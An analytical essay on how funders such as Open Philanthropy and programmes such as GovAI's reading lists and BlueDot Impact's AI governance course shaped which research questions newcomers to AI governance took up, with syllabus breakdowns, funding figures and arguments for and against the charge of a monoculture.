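# How fellowships, reading groups and courses taught a shared set of AI governance questions

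## How a training programme can pass on research questions

AI governance is the study and practice of the rules, institutions and agreements that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. These include laws, treaties, technical standards and the internal policies of AI companies. It only recently became a field with its own courses and job titles. From about 2018, a small set of reading lists, free online courses and paid fellowships began to bring newcomers in. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation in San Francisco that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, funded many of these efforts.

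Introductory materials explain terms and show newcomers which problems people in the field think are worth a year's work. A canonical question is one that these materials repeatedly present as a problem newcomers should work on, such as how rival states could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. Many people in AI governance now work on the field's canonical questions. The courses may have given them those interests, or may have attracted people who already had them.

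### Who paid, and why

The funder's reasoning goes back to 2016, when Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI, argued for making it a major priority. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term transformative AI for systems that bring about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He added a more detailed test, which a system could meet in any of three ways:

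- It could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a change.
- It could do, at roughly human cost, the work that made up most full-time jobs or over half of world wages in 2016.
- It could be a technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, advanced enough to drive the change itself.

He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more.

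In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky judged work on reducing these risks by its importance, neglectedness and tractability. He argued that misuse or accidents could be globally catastrophic and that few organisations were working to prevent this. Most of those organisations had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Tractability worried him most, since the technology might be more than a century away. He answered partly that philanthropy is good at giving slow, steady support while a field grows, and that having more people thinking about the risks could prove useful even if their early work did not. This reasoning supports training people as much as it supports funding projects.

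He also said he would tentatively leave job losses and inequality to others, because they would probably develop gradually, fell short of a global catastrophe and already had more people working on them. He said this could easily change.

Open Philanthropy made an early grant in 2017, giving Yale University $299,320 for research on the global politics of AI under the political scientist Allan Dafoe. In July 2018, according to its *Future of Humanity Institute* grant page, it recommended up to £13.4 million over three years for that institute, a research centre at Oxford. Part of this was for an education and training programme, and part was to keep and attract talent in biosecurity and in the institute's Governance of AI programme. This looks like the earliest funding for training, although the award covered much besides AI. Scholarships specifically for AI policy followed in March 2020,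 worth $593,540 according to Open Philanthropy's *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers* page. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe Open Philanthropy as the sector's main grantmaker, with $330 million in grants by 2023, though it was never the only donor. Elon Musk, for example, had given $10 million for research on AI risk.

Open Philanthropy gave its reasons most fully in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, from late 2020. The post ties the focus on transformative AI to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Open Philanthropy also said there was much it did not know about remedies. For example, it did not know whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk or hand the lead to countries with lower safety standards. It worked through how this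 kind of doubt affects the value of a grant. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 a unit. If a second $1 million grant has the same chance of success but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected value is 40 − 20 = 20 units, and the cost per unit doubles to $50,000.

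Because of this doubt, Open Philanthropy favoured research into which goals were worth pursuing, a few goals it had come to trust, advice for governments and companies, and field-building. The EA Forum page *Building the field of AI safety* defines field-building as "growing, shaping or otherwise improving" a community. The funder therefore had a fairly firm view of the problem but was less sure how to solve it, so any ideas its funding passed on were more likely to be questions than answers.

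### What the programmes consist of

A reading list is the cheapest kind of training, and anyone can use a published one without applying to a programme. AISST, a student group at Harvard, published a draft list for its summer 2025 policy fellowship that separates the readings everyone does together from "additional readings" for participants who are especially interested.

A discussion course adds a timetable and other people. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that says it has trained over 5,000 people since 2022, runs free online courses with two to three hours of reading a week. Participants usually discuss the reading in small groups led by a facilitator, who need not be an expert.

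Participants in a research fellowship produce a piece of work. Many of these programmes are seasonal fellowships, which pay newcomers to carry out a supervised project over about three months. Pivotal's *9 Weeks of Mentored AI Safety Research in London* announces a slightly shorter one, with a stipend of £6,000–8,000 and a mentor from an established organisation. Most fellows finish a paper or report of 10 to 20 pages.

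A policy placement puts someone to work inside an institution that already has its own work to do. Open Philanthropy offered training, mentorship and help in finding a host in Washington, DC, followed by 6 or 12 months of funded full-time work. It recorded that members of the 2022 cohort went to hosts including the Brookings Institution, a Senate subcommittee and the Defense Department. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* lists the cost of that cohort as $2.87 million. Open Philanthropy later closed the scheme, but the Horizon Fellowship does similar work. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) advertised Horizon's 2027 places.

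### Five routes from training to research

These programmes can influence what participants research without assigning topics. The organisers of the Future of Humanity Institute's *Research Scholars Programme* promised early-career people "the freedom to explore", and in the same description hoped that many would go on to work in or near the institute's own areas. Both the promise and the hope can be sincere, and there are at least five ways the hope could come true without scholars losing that freedom.

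The simplest way for a programme to pass on research questions is through admission. In its 2020 post, Open Philanthropy described field-building partly as identifying capable people with a passion for making transformative AI turn out well. A programme that recruits on that basis will produce graduates who share the funder's concerns even if it teaches them nothing. Actual criteria can be more mixed. The organisers of a fellowship at Sydney AI Safety prefer applicants who are open to changing direction, but they view those with a settled path more favourably if the proposal is novel. Applicants presumably care about AI safety already, so these criteria favour people who share the cause but are flexible about their topic.

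A course exposes students to the problems on its syllabus and gives them readings on those problems, but they may never encounter the ones it leaves out. Open Philanthropy offered academics grants, typically of $30,000–50,000, to develop university courses on AI alignment (making AI systems reliably do what their designers intend), the long-run effects of transformative AI, catastrophic biological risks, effective altruism, longtermism and related subjects. The list did not include discrimination or privacy. Applicants could propose other topics connected to the funder's areas, however, and it would have been glad to fund a course on growth and labour. Lecturers could depart from their outlines as long as they kept to the agreed topic.

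Supervision narrows the choice of questions further. Pivotal pairs its fellows with mentors from organisations such as Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute and GovAI, the governance research group that began at the Future of Humanity Institute. The fellowship lasts nine weeks, which is not long to find a good question. A mentor usually has several already, and knows which of them a beginner could finish.

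Programmes also pass on questions through a shared vocabulary and network. Karnofsky introduced "transformative AI" as his own term in 2016. Good Ventures' entry for a $25.6 million grant to BlueDot gives BlueDot's mission as building the workforce to "safely navigate transformative AI". (BlueDot's own site has "advanced AI" there.) The term sorts technologies by the size of their effect, which makes some research easy to describe but leaves other research, such as work on wrongful benefit decisions, without an obvious place. Graduates keep using the terms because they keep talking to each other. AI Safety Fundamentals' page for BlueDot's *AI Governance Course* promises membership of a community of thousands. BlueDot also runs an alumni directory and a Slack workspace, and lists alumni at companies building frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

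Finally, a fellowship is a credential, and fellows who will soon need a job at a think tank, for example, have good reason to choose topics that think tanks want to read about. Campos and Schiff point out that early funders had to back people without the usual signals of credibility, because the field had no specialised curriculum or degree. Open Philanthropy listed "credentialing methods" among the assets it wanted to build. Founders Pledge reported in its *Horizon Institute for Public Service* assessment that every fellow who had completed Horizon's programme had stayed in policy or public service, but cautioned that it was too early to judge the effect on careers.

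### Telling the routes apart

Admission produces a selection effect, which is a difference between trainees and others that existed before the training. Exposure, supervision and the network, if they work, produce a training effect, which is a change in what a person studies that would not have happened without the programme. The credential's effect is hard to assign to either training or later funding, because the programme helps the trainee get funded but the funder sets the topic.

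| Route | What one should see if it matters most | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Applicants name much the same topics before the programme as afterwards; people who narrowly missed a place go on to similar work | Participants change topic and the near misses do not |
| Exposure | Topics follow the edition of the reading list a cohort used; people who read the list on their own shift too | A revised list leaves the next cohort's choices where they were |
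| Supervision | Fellows with the same readings divide according to mentor | A fellow's topic has no relation to the mentor's earlier work |
| Vocabulary and network | Graduates share terms, citations and co-authors even across different topics, and more so the longer they stay in touch | Graduates frame a topic just as outsiders do |
| Credential | Topics change when people change jobs or funders change priorities, whatever year the training took place | Topics survive changes of job and funding |

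In practice, the rows overlap. A fellow may have applied in order to work with a particular mentor, in which case the apparent effect of supervision is partly an effect of admission. Timing helps a little in telling them apart. If admission explains the questions fellows work on, their interests should already differ from other people's before the first day. If exposure does, their interests should shift within weeks, and if the credential does, they should change little until the job search begins.

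### The charge and the defence

The strongest criticism the evidence supports is that one funder with a distinctive philosophy decided which harms from AI mattered most, then paid for the courses, the fellowships, many of the institutes that supplied the mentors and some of the organisations that hired the graduates. The funder could have this influence without giving anyone orders. Campos and Schiff write that this money let Open Philanthropy "express its strategic preferences and ideology through numerous channels", and they report a criticism of AI safety as a "near-monoculture". Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that this community's recruitment and its production of knowledge reinforce each other. They open with an imagined student who joins a campus group, does its reading and ends up building language models at a technology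 company. On this view, subjects left out of the canon are neglected. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, observe that a field's boundaries affect what its researchers read, whom they work with and who counts as an expert in public debate. They find that researchers often treat bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal to AI safety.

Defenders can accept most of these facts. Somebody had to write the first syllabus, and it would have reflected the views of whoever wrote it. Karnofsky published his reasons, and he gave less attention to jobs and inequality partly because others were already working on them. If so, a course on neglected risks broadens the study of AI as a whole, even if the course itself looks narrow. Campos and Schiff lend this some support when they describe AI ethics, the older tradition concerned with bias and accountability, as unusually successful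 in getting governments' attention. Open Philanthropy also said it would fund useful work whether or not the grantee cared about transformative AI, and it invited "original (including critical)" approaches to the university courses it paid for.

Another argument is that people came to similar concerns independently of the courses. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 citing his concern about AI risks, and Yoshua Bengio signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Both were eminent computer scientists long before any of these courses existed, so a reading list is unlikely to explain their views. A critic could answer that the letter came from the Future of Life Institute, an Open Philanthropy grantee, and that the views of famous signatories are little evidence of how a 23-year-old picks a research topic.

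The canon alone cannot settle this, because every field has one. Economics students everywhere study inflation and unemployment, and nobody takes that as proof of capture. If a question matters, the people who write syllabuses and the people who do research should both arrive at it, whether or not either group influences the other. One would need to know what a given fellow would have studied without the programme. Campos and Schiff describe the same problem in grantmaking: the impact of a grant to Alice is the difference between what happened and what would have happened had she not received it, and only what happened is on record.

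Dates are also limited evidence of a programme's influence. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the public, governments and funders all turned towards AI policy within months, and Open Philanthropy rapidly increased its grants in the area. A cohort that read a new syllabus in 2023 and wrote on new topics may have been influenced by the syllabus or by the news. Cases where the syllabus and the news differ are more informative, such as a question that courses emphasise to newcomers but outsiders ignore, or one that newspapers cover heavily but reading lists omit.

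## 2018–2021: The first research agenda becomes a reading list

AI governance had reading lists several years before ChatGPT, so the news coverage that followed its release could not have shaped them. Several can be traced to a catalogue of research questions by the political scientist Allan Dafoe. Open Philanthropy had funded his work at Yale in 2017, and by August 2018, when he released the first full version of the catalogue, he was directing the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

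Dafoe (2018) wrote *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* for people who wanted to start work in the field. In its annual report, GovAI (2018) called the agenda the most comprehensive attempt so far to introduce and orient researchers, and named Open Philanthropy among its funders. Dafoe listed two Open Philanthropy staff members, Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, among the people whose comments, conversations and related work had especially helped him. Some of the funder's thinking had therefore reached the agenda before anyone taught from it.

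### The agenda, part by part

Dafoe defined AI governance as the study of how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI. That makes the transition the main subject, rather than the AI products already on sale. To explain the urgency, he asked readers to imagine that in a year's time a leading laboratory sees a breakthrough coming. With a big push, it could have superhuman abilities in areas such as cyber-operations, persuasion or AI research within 6 to 24 months. The governance problem is to prepare for this and for the other high-stakes effects of advanced AI. He listed four sources of catastrophe:

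- Rulers could use surveillance, manipulation and autonomous weapons to build a dictatorship that nobody can remove.
- AI could tempt a great power into a preventive war, or escalate a crisis faster than people can manage.
- Developers could build superhuman systems whose goals do not match human values.
- Competition could force everyone to give up what they value in order to keep up, which Dafoe called value erosion.

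He borrowed Karnofsky's term transformative AI but broadened it to include any advanced AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power. He thought the broader term would help researchers join the wider debate about AI but might also distract them from the largest effects.

The agenda has three parts, which Dafoe explained by comparing the field to planning a new city. Work on the "technical landscape" is like studying the price and strength of steel. "AI politics" corresponds to the conflicts and bargains among developers, residents and businesses, and "ideal governance" corresponds to a master plan they could all accept. In *Governing the AI Revolution*, a talk he gave at Stanford while he was at Yale, Dafoe used almost the same division but called only the last part "AI governance".

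In the technical part, Dafoe asked what AI systems might be able to do, how fast they could get there and how hard it would be to make them safe. He used a small formula to show one way that progress could be sudden. Suppose progress equals the smallest of three inputs, so that f(X, Y, Z) = min(X, Y, Z). If Y and Z are already at 1 and X is at 0, progress is 0, and it jumps to 1 as soon as X reaches 1. AI could advance suddenly in this way if a large stock of computers already existed when someone found the right algorithm. Dafoe also wanted better measures of computing power, talent and data, along with models that predict capabilities from them and forecasts that people could later check.

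His questions about safety were partly about cost. If developers can reliably prevent catastrophe for 1–10% of what a system costs to build, the problem is easy. At 10–100%, much depends on whether profit, lawsuits and regulation push companies towards caution. Above 100%, he compared the task to building a spacecraft for a moon landing without ever doing a test launch. These figures matter for governance because developers compete. The world may manage without radical new institutions if safety reduces performance only slightly and a small lead brings little extra money or power, but it may need them if both effects are large.

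The questions on politics range much more widely. The domestic ones are whether AI would strengthen dictators, what governments could do about inequality and lost jobs, and how public opinion might suddenly turn. Those about the world economy concern whether a few companies would capture most of the value and whether countries would compete to tax them less. The questions on international security are when a state might take control of AI research, what makes a race between countries dangerous, and how countries could avoid or end one.

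Dafoe partly answered the last of these questions. He conjectured that countries are more likely to cooperate when they share a strong interest in an agreement, trust each other, agree on what compliance means, can verify it quickly, risk little if another country cheats and gain little by cheating themselves. AI looked worse than other fields on the last four conditions, though he thought research might make verification easier and cheating less dangerous. He also described four kinds of international body, from weakest to strongest: one that sets safety standards, one that also rules on violations and authorises sanctions, one that can enforce the rules itself, and one with a monopoly on the dangerous technology. He considered the standards body almost certainly feasible. In 2018 Dafoe was asking newcomers to work on how rivals could verify an agreement, which is now a canonical question.

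Finally, ideal governance is about what people would build if they could cooperate well enough. It covers which values people share and which institutions could provide security without becoming tyrannical. Dafoe called this the least developed part, both in the agenda and among people working on AI governance. He recommended learning from political scientists and recruiting them rather than trying to reinvent good government.

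### What Dafoe left out and what he put first

Dafoe wrote in the preface that he focused the agenda on extreme risks because his readers, many of them members of the effective altruism community, prioritized extreme stakes. He added that markets often fail to deal with such risks and that preparing for them can take time, but he did not claim that they were necessarily the most important risks. He called the document "an introduction, not the introduction", admitted that parts of it went beyond his expertise, and declined to give strong advice about which work should come first.

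Dafoe introduced international security as potentially the most important of the political topics. He thought domestic politics mattered less if human-level AI was only about ten years away, and that international economics mattered most while AI brought no strategic military advantage. No numbered section of the agenda deals with discrimination. He mentioned that Google's photo service had labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas, but only to make the technical point that Google's fix, removing the label, would not work for other faults. A researcher in AI ethics would probably have treated the mislabelling as a problem in its own right.

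Dafoe advised researchers to choose a question using the funder's three tests of importance, tractability and neglectedness, along with their own skills and interests. He wrote that the simplest rule was to begin with whatever "most grab[s] you" and start working furiously. Newcomers who take this advice are free to choose any question, but they will probably choose one that Dafoe had just listed.

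### The case for investing in people

Two years later, *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (Dafoe, 2020) argued for a broader field. Dafoe wrote mainly for longtermists. He observed that many of them came to AI governance through what he called the superintelligence perspective, which centres on an AI agent vastly more capable than humans. If so, their concerns were at least partly a selection effect. He asked them to consider two other perspectives. In the "ecology" perspective, many different AI systems and services together outperform humans, and no single agent ever takes over. In the "general purpose technology" perspective, AI resembles electricity or steam power, and even unremarkable systems can change economies, armies and governments.

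These perspectives draw attention to what Dafoe called structural risks, which no one person or group could have prevented by being more careful or better motivated. The combustion engine contributed to urban sprawl, strategic bombing and climate change, but it is hard to blame any individual for them. AI could similarly make nuclear deterrence less stable. If it gets better at interpreting satellite images and data from undersea sensors, a country may more easily locate a rival's missiles and submarines. The rival then has more reason to fear a first strike, and a crisis between them becomes more dangerous, even if every engineer involved did careful work.

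Dafoe's other examples included inequality, the displacement of workers, surveillance and the effect of social media on democratic debate. He listed them because they could make an existential catastrophe more likely, much as smoking makes cancer more likely. This gives a longtermist a reason to study jobs or inequality, which Karnofsky had tentatively left to others in 2016, but the reason still depends on existential risk. Dafoe said he wanted the field to be a "Metropolis" with close ties to computer science, social science and policymaking, rather than an isolated island.

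The essay also describes what Dafoe called the product model of research, in which a funder pays for a written answer, much as a government might pay for a vaccine. He thought this model left out most of the value of AI governance research, perhaps 80%. That value came from expertise, prestige, connections and a larger field, and from "screening, training, credentialing, and placing junior researchers". For technical work on AI safety, he thought the written product made up a larger share of the value, though still less than half.

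Dafoe gave no calculation for the 80%, and he was running a centre that trained junior researchers. He argued for it from the history of nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early that the world would need to control them. But the attempt at international control in 1945 and 1946 depended on details nobody could have foreseen, including espionage, Soviet–American bargaining and the personalities of a few officials. Dafoe concluded that a plan for the international control of AI, written many years ahead, was almost certain to fail, but that trying to write one could still produce people who understood the problem and had the standing to help when the time came.

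A programme that fixed its graduates' topics for life would have failed by Dafoe's standard, because he wanted experts who could adapt. But his list begins with screening, so he expected some of the value to come from choosing the right people as well as from changing them.

Dafoe published the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum on 17 September 2020. According to GovAI (2020), it won a prize there and was the month's most highly voted post. Organisers of student groups often used the forum, so they were likely to come across the essay. By then, GovAI had 9 core researchers and 21 affiliates and collaborators.

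### A weekly group in Oxford

By then at least one student group had taught a course on AI governance. In the spring of 2020, Effective Altruism Oxford ran a weekly reading group using a syllabus by Markus Anderljung of GovAI, which covered nine topics with two or three readings on each. Participants read for about two hours a week, wrote notes in a shared document, and then met for an hour-long call to summarise each piece and discuss the notes. When the group ended, its organisers published a guide for others who wanted to run one.

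Their reasons were mostly practical. The group had taken little effort to run, which mattered because the organiser who wrote the guide was new to the subject. They thought much of the group's value came from having a list that balanced breadth and depth, compiled by someone who understood the field very well. An organiser who knows little about AI governance can hardly judge whether a list omits something important, so it was sensible to trust an expert. Relying on one also meant that a single researcher at GovAI had chosen the questions for everyone in the group.

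About five people, including the organiser, came nearly every week, and around ten came at least once. The group clashed with exams, and the organisers had not advertised it widely. They recruited from members who had already completed the society's in-depth programme, which followed an introductory one. These participants had spent many hours on effective altruism before the first reading on AI governance, so the nine weeks of reading alone cannot explain what they went on to study.

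The members seem to have read critically, though the evidence is one organiser's impression of a very small group. The organiser reported that they led the discussions themselves, formed their own views and were happy to criticise the readings. One decided that AI governance was a less promising career than they had thought, because they were not an exceptional fit for it, and the organiser counted this as a success. Others planned to keep meeting, with a different person presenting a paper each week. The readings may still have had a more modest influence, since people can disagree with every reading on a topic and still come away thinking that the topic is important.

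The organisers considered using the group to reach students in relevant subjects who had barely heard of effective altruism. They worried that a badly run group would give these students a poor impression of the movement, and suggested it would need an organiser who knew the material better. Such a group would have been a better test of the effect of exposure to the material, because its members would have started with fewer of the movement's concerns.

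### More lists from the same circle

Some of the agenda's contributors also made reading lists. Matthijs Maas, Carrick Flynn and Sophie-Charlotte Fischer compiled *Reading Guide for the Global Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) for the Future of Humanity Institute. In the agenda, Dafoe had thanked Maas and Flynn, cited Fischer's earlier reading list on industry self-regulation, and recommended Remco Zwetsloot's syllabus on AI and international security. Fischer also wrote a syllabus on AI and China with three co-authors, which GovAI published in 2020.

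80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation with roots in effective altruism, maintained another list, the *AI policy and security/safety introductory reading list*, and used stars to mark how strongly it recommended each item. Dafoe's essay has three stars and his agenda has one. The organisation stated at the top that the list took a security and safety perspective, and it linked to lists from other perspectives, including one from Harvard on ethics and governance.

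### A syllabus compiled from four others

The compiler of a syllabus from about 2021 named four earlier reading lists as sources. One came from a contributor working with several people at the Future of Humanity Institute, and another from an earlier reading group in Oxford. The other two were a set of personal recommendations and the fifth week of a course on existential risk. Mauricio (2020), in *Social sciences & existential risk*, designed that course to cover nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI.

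The syllabus opens with Dafoe's essay and pages 5 to 13 of his agenda, which contain the four catastrophes, the definition of transformative AI and an overview of the questions. It does not assign the preface on pages 2 and 3, where Dafoe explains why he concentrated on extreme risks and warns readers not to treat the agenda as authoritative, though anyone who opened the file would have passed those pages on the way to page 5.

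Four more sessions follow, on forecasting, China, near-term versus long-term concerns, and US public opinion. The counts below include joint authors and treat a two-part article as one reading.

| Session | Core readings | Core readings with an author at or affiliated with GovAI | Further readings | All readings by Open Philanthropy staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Forecasting | 3 | 2 | 14 | 5 |
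| AI and China | 2 | 1 | 17 | 0 |
| Near-term against long-term concerns | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| US public opinion | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 8 | 37 | 6 |

The funder's staff wrote six of the 48 readings. None of the six was core, so participants who read only the core material, as the Oxford group aimed to, would have read nothing by the funder's staff. One of the six is a blog post by Muehlhauser, and the other five are optional readings on when transformative AI might arrive. These include a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, a model of long-run economic growth by David Roodman, and Tom Davidson's attempt to estimate the date from little more than how long people have been trying to build such AI.

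GovAI's influence was much greater. People who worked there or were affiliated with it wrote or co-wrote eight of the eleven core readings, and Dafoe was an author of four. Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and the European Research Council all helped fund GovAI, so some of Open Philanthropy's influence may have come through the centre. But few groups were working on these questions at the time, so a compiler with no loyalty to GovAI might well have chosen much the same readings.

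The forecasting session came closest to the funder's own concerns, because it opened with the question of when, if ever, AI would transform society as drastically as the Industrial Revolution. The three core readings did not settle the question. The first was a survey of AI researchers. In the second, OpenAI estimated that the computing power used by leading systems had doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018, and treated this as a reason to expect rapid progress. In the third, Ben Garfinkel of GovAI argued that the same trend supported the opposite conclusion. Whichever view participants took, they had spent the week thinking about how soon powerful AI would arrive.

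The session on China dealt mainly with competition between states. In one core reading, Jeffrey Ding of GovAI argued that China was not poised to overtake the United States in AI. The optional readings include two on computer chips and export controls, two on cooperation over safety, and two on China's social credit system. Of all the readings in the finished sessions, those on social credit address government surveillance most directly, so participants would have encountered surveillance mainly as something that happens in China. Dafoe had presented it in the agenda as a danger for any government, including democratic ones.

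The syllabus is narrower than the agenda. None of the core readings is mainly about jobs, inequality, discrimination, the power of large companies or lower-income countries, although Dafoe had asked about most of these. This may be partly because the compiler never finished. According to a note after the session on public opinion, the rest is in flux, and a rough draft of another week includes a White House paper from 2016 and an article on AI and bioethics. The omissions still affected anyone who used the syllabus as it stood, but they are weak evidence that the compiler thought these subjects unimportant.

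The syllabus also shows signs of haste. Its forecasting session lists the survey of AI researchers twice, the second time credited to two people who did not write it. Somebody later added a warning that the syllabus was old and not very good, with a link to a newer one. Dafoe's agenda lasted longer as teaching material. An online course that began soon afterwards assigned sections of *AI Governance* in its fourth week.

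### Copying and agreement between lists

Six of the compiled syllabus's eleven core readings are also on the 80,000 Hours list. This overlap adds little evidence that the six works deserved their place, because the compiler had the 80,000 Hours list to hand, linked to it, and may have chosen from it. The overlap would be good evidence if the two sets of organisers had searched the literature separately. Similarly, an essay that appears on ten reading lists might have been chosen by one organiser and copied by the other nine.

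*Law x Effective Altruism Intro Syllabus* (2022), from McGill's Law x Effective Altruism Group in Montreal, is unusually clear about its sources. Its acknowledgments credit a curriculum by people from 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Legal Priorities Project, a research organisation, and say that one of those people gave permission to modify it. They also credit the Legal Priorities Project's own syllabus and reading group, and the Centre for Effective Altruism's pack of materials for organisers. The McGill organisers seem to have kept some of the text unchanged, since the first page describes sessions of an hour and a half and a later page gives their length as 75 minutes.

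Lecturers often copy from each other's courses in this way. It saves volunteers weeks of work and spares students a list put together by someone who does not know the subject. It also allowed a few organisations to influence groups they had never met. At McGill, the borrowed material included weeks for all participants on longtermism and existential risk, and five pieces by Open Philanthropy among the optional readings on emerging technologies.

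AI itself received less attention. In the week on emerging technologies, participants chose two required readings from a list that dealt mostly with pandemics, biological weapons and conflict between great powers. Every reading mainly about AI was optional. Regulating AI was one of four topics prepared for two later weeks, alongside animal law, new holders of legal rights and better decision-making in institutions. The organisers also invited members to suggest other topics, so a group could finish all eight weeks without a session on AI governance.

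## 2021–2023: The online governance course and its 2023 reading list

In November 2021, student organisers were still compiling their own reading lists when a new online course gave them a ready-made alternative. In the announcement for the AI Governance Fundamentals programme, the course's author at AI Safety Fundamentals wrote that people interested in transformative AI had "no scalable introduction to the field" that combined breadth, depth, context, accountability and information about careers. Even a few of these were hard to find. A good reading list could provide breadth and depth, but accountability requires other people who will notice if someone hasn't done the reading.

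The governance course grew out of a technical course in which Effective Altruism Cambridge had been teaching newcomers about the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. A recent round of the technical course had about 150 participants and 25 facilitators. The organisers first planned a governance track that would replace three weeks of the technical readings, but in November they announced a full 11-week course. It had eight weeks of readings, group discussions and talks, and a four-week project that presumably overlapped with the last of those weeks. They expected the course to take two to four hours a week.

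The team became a separate non-profit in August 2022, according to BlueDot Impact's *Who we are*. BlueDot Impact's *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals* describes it as a spin-out from Cambridge Effective Altruism, founded by the people who had mainly run the earlier rounds. In its founding announcement, BlueDot Impact said it wanted more people to work on the world's most pressing problems "in an informed way". It thought many capable people already wanted to do this but needed support to take "the career-switching leap". The announcement was public, so applicants could have read that BlueDot hoped to change what they worked on.

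### Who took part, and what they did each week

In the July to September 2023 round, BlueDot Impact asked participants for about five hours a week. They read for an hour and a half to two hours, discussed the readings online in a small group for about an hour and a half, and had roughly another hour to question an expert. After eight weeks they began a four-week project, in which they could work out their own view of the field or write something to show employers.

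BlueDot grouped participants by how much they already knew about policy. It expected facilitators to know enough about AI governance to answer questions and suggest further reading. Facilitators applied through the same form as participants, and could do so if they had worked in the field or felt they knew the course material well. Some may have learned the subject mostly from an earlier edition of the reading list they were teaching.

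The course was free for participants, but such courses cost money to run. Facilitators of the technical course had been offered $1,000 for two to three hours a week over eight weeks. Donors have funded BlueDot Impact, which says it has raised $71 million in total. The $25.6 million grant that Good Ventures lists would be over a third of that. Neither sum is the 2023 course's budget, and most of the money probably came later.

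BlueDot warned that it could not accept everyone. It said the course would particularly help three kinds of people: those with policy experience who were keen to reduce risks from AI, those with a technical background who wanted to contribute to AI governance, and students or early-career people considering a career in reducing risks from advanced AI. Two of these descriptions imply that the applicant already cares about these risks. But BlueDot also expected at least a quarter of participants to fit none of the three, so the selection was looser than the descriptions suggest.

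The list was public, so people BlueDot turned down could still read it. When someone with limited English asked about taking the course without online meetings, BlueDot told them to work through the curriculum in their own time. The hosts of an *AI Governance High Energy Reading Group* organised their own discussions of the published curriculum and gave members roles such as presenter, summariser and diagrammer. In October 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism recommended the curriculum as a foundation for research or policy work on transformative AI. People who used it outside the course read the same material without BlueDot's admissions process or facilitators, though they too had chosen to study it.

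### The 2023 list, week by week

One participant in the summer round published *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)* (2023), a set of notes listing the readings and the time each week required. The same person had written *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* (2023) about the technical course a few months earlier, and mentioned thousands of hours of training in AI, so the notes are poor evidence of how a beginner experienced the course. They are good evidence of the reading list, and the core readings match BlueDot's own pages for weeks 2 to 6, including BlueDot Impact's *Challenges in achieving AI safety*.

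Week 1 introduced machine learning with two videos on neural networks from the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, two pieces by the researcher Richard Ngo and an explanation of ChatGPT. It also included Ben Buchanan's paper on what data, algorithms and computing power mean for national security strategy. Weeks 2 and 3 covered catastrophic risks and the difficulty of making AI safe. The readings included Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), which argued that far fewer people were working on the problem than outsiders supposed, but that it was solvable "if we get our act together". The article thus presented the problem as neglected and tractable, two of the three tests that Karnofsky had used to choose causes for Open Philanthropy. Newcomers who accepted this argument had a good reason to join the field.

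The next three weeks formed a single argument, each building on the last, which BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance (2023)* (2023) sets out in its overview. Week 4 covered standards and regulations, such as security measures and tests for dangerous abilities, which could reduce extreme risks from frontier AI in the countries that adopt them. Other countries might not regulate, so week 5 covered how a "cautious coalition" of countries could stay ahead in AI, using export controls on hardware, information security and immigration policy, and use its lead to reduce risks. Week 6 covered how the coalition could also try to expand through treaties, if its members could check compliance without exposing one another's secrets. BlueDot presented these as approaches to examine and acknowledged "much uncertainty and debate".

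Week 7 covered other proposals. Participants read OpenAI's charter and its announcement of a new company structure, Karnofsky on what AI companies could do, Katja Grace on slowing AI down, and Dafoe's 2018 agenda. Week 8 was about careers.

| Week | Minutes in the participant's notes | Minutes on BlueDot's site | Readings | By the course provider | By Open Philanthropy staff | Dated 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
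| 1. Machine learning | 100 | 120 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2. Catastrophic risks | 80 | 76 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3. Difficulty of AI safety | 80 | 76 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 4. Standards and regulations | 100 | 100 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 5. Non-proliferation | 100 | 101 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 6. International agreements | 100 | 101 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 7. Additional proposals | 60 | 58 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 8. Careers | 75 | not listed | 6 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
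| Total | 695 | 632 for seven weeks | 41 | 11 | 4 | 20 |

### How the time divides

The eight weeks total 695 minutes in the participant's notes. The three weeks on standards, non-proliferation and international agreements take 300 minutes (43%), and the two weeks on risks take 160 (23%). Machine learning and careers would be included whatever the course's position on what governments should do. Without them, the three policy weeks make up 58% of the remaining 520 minutes.

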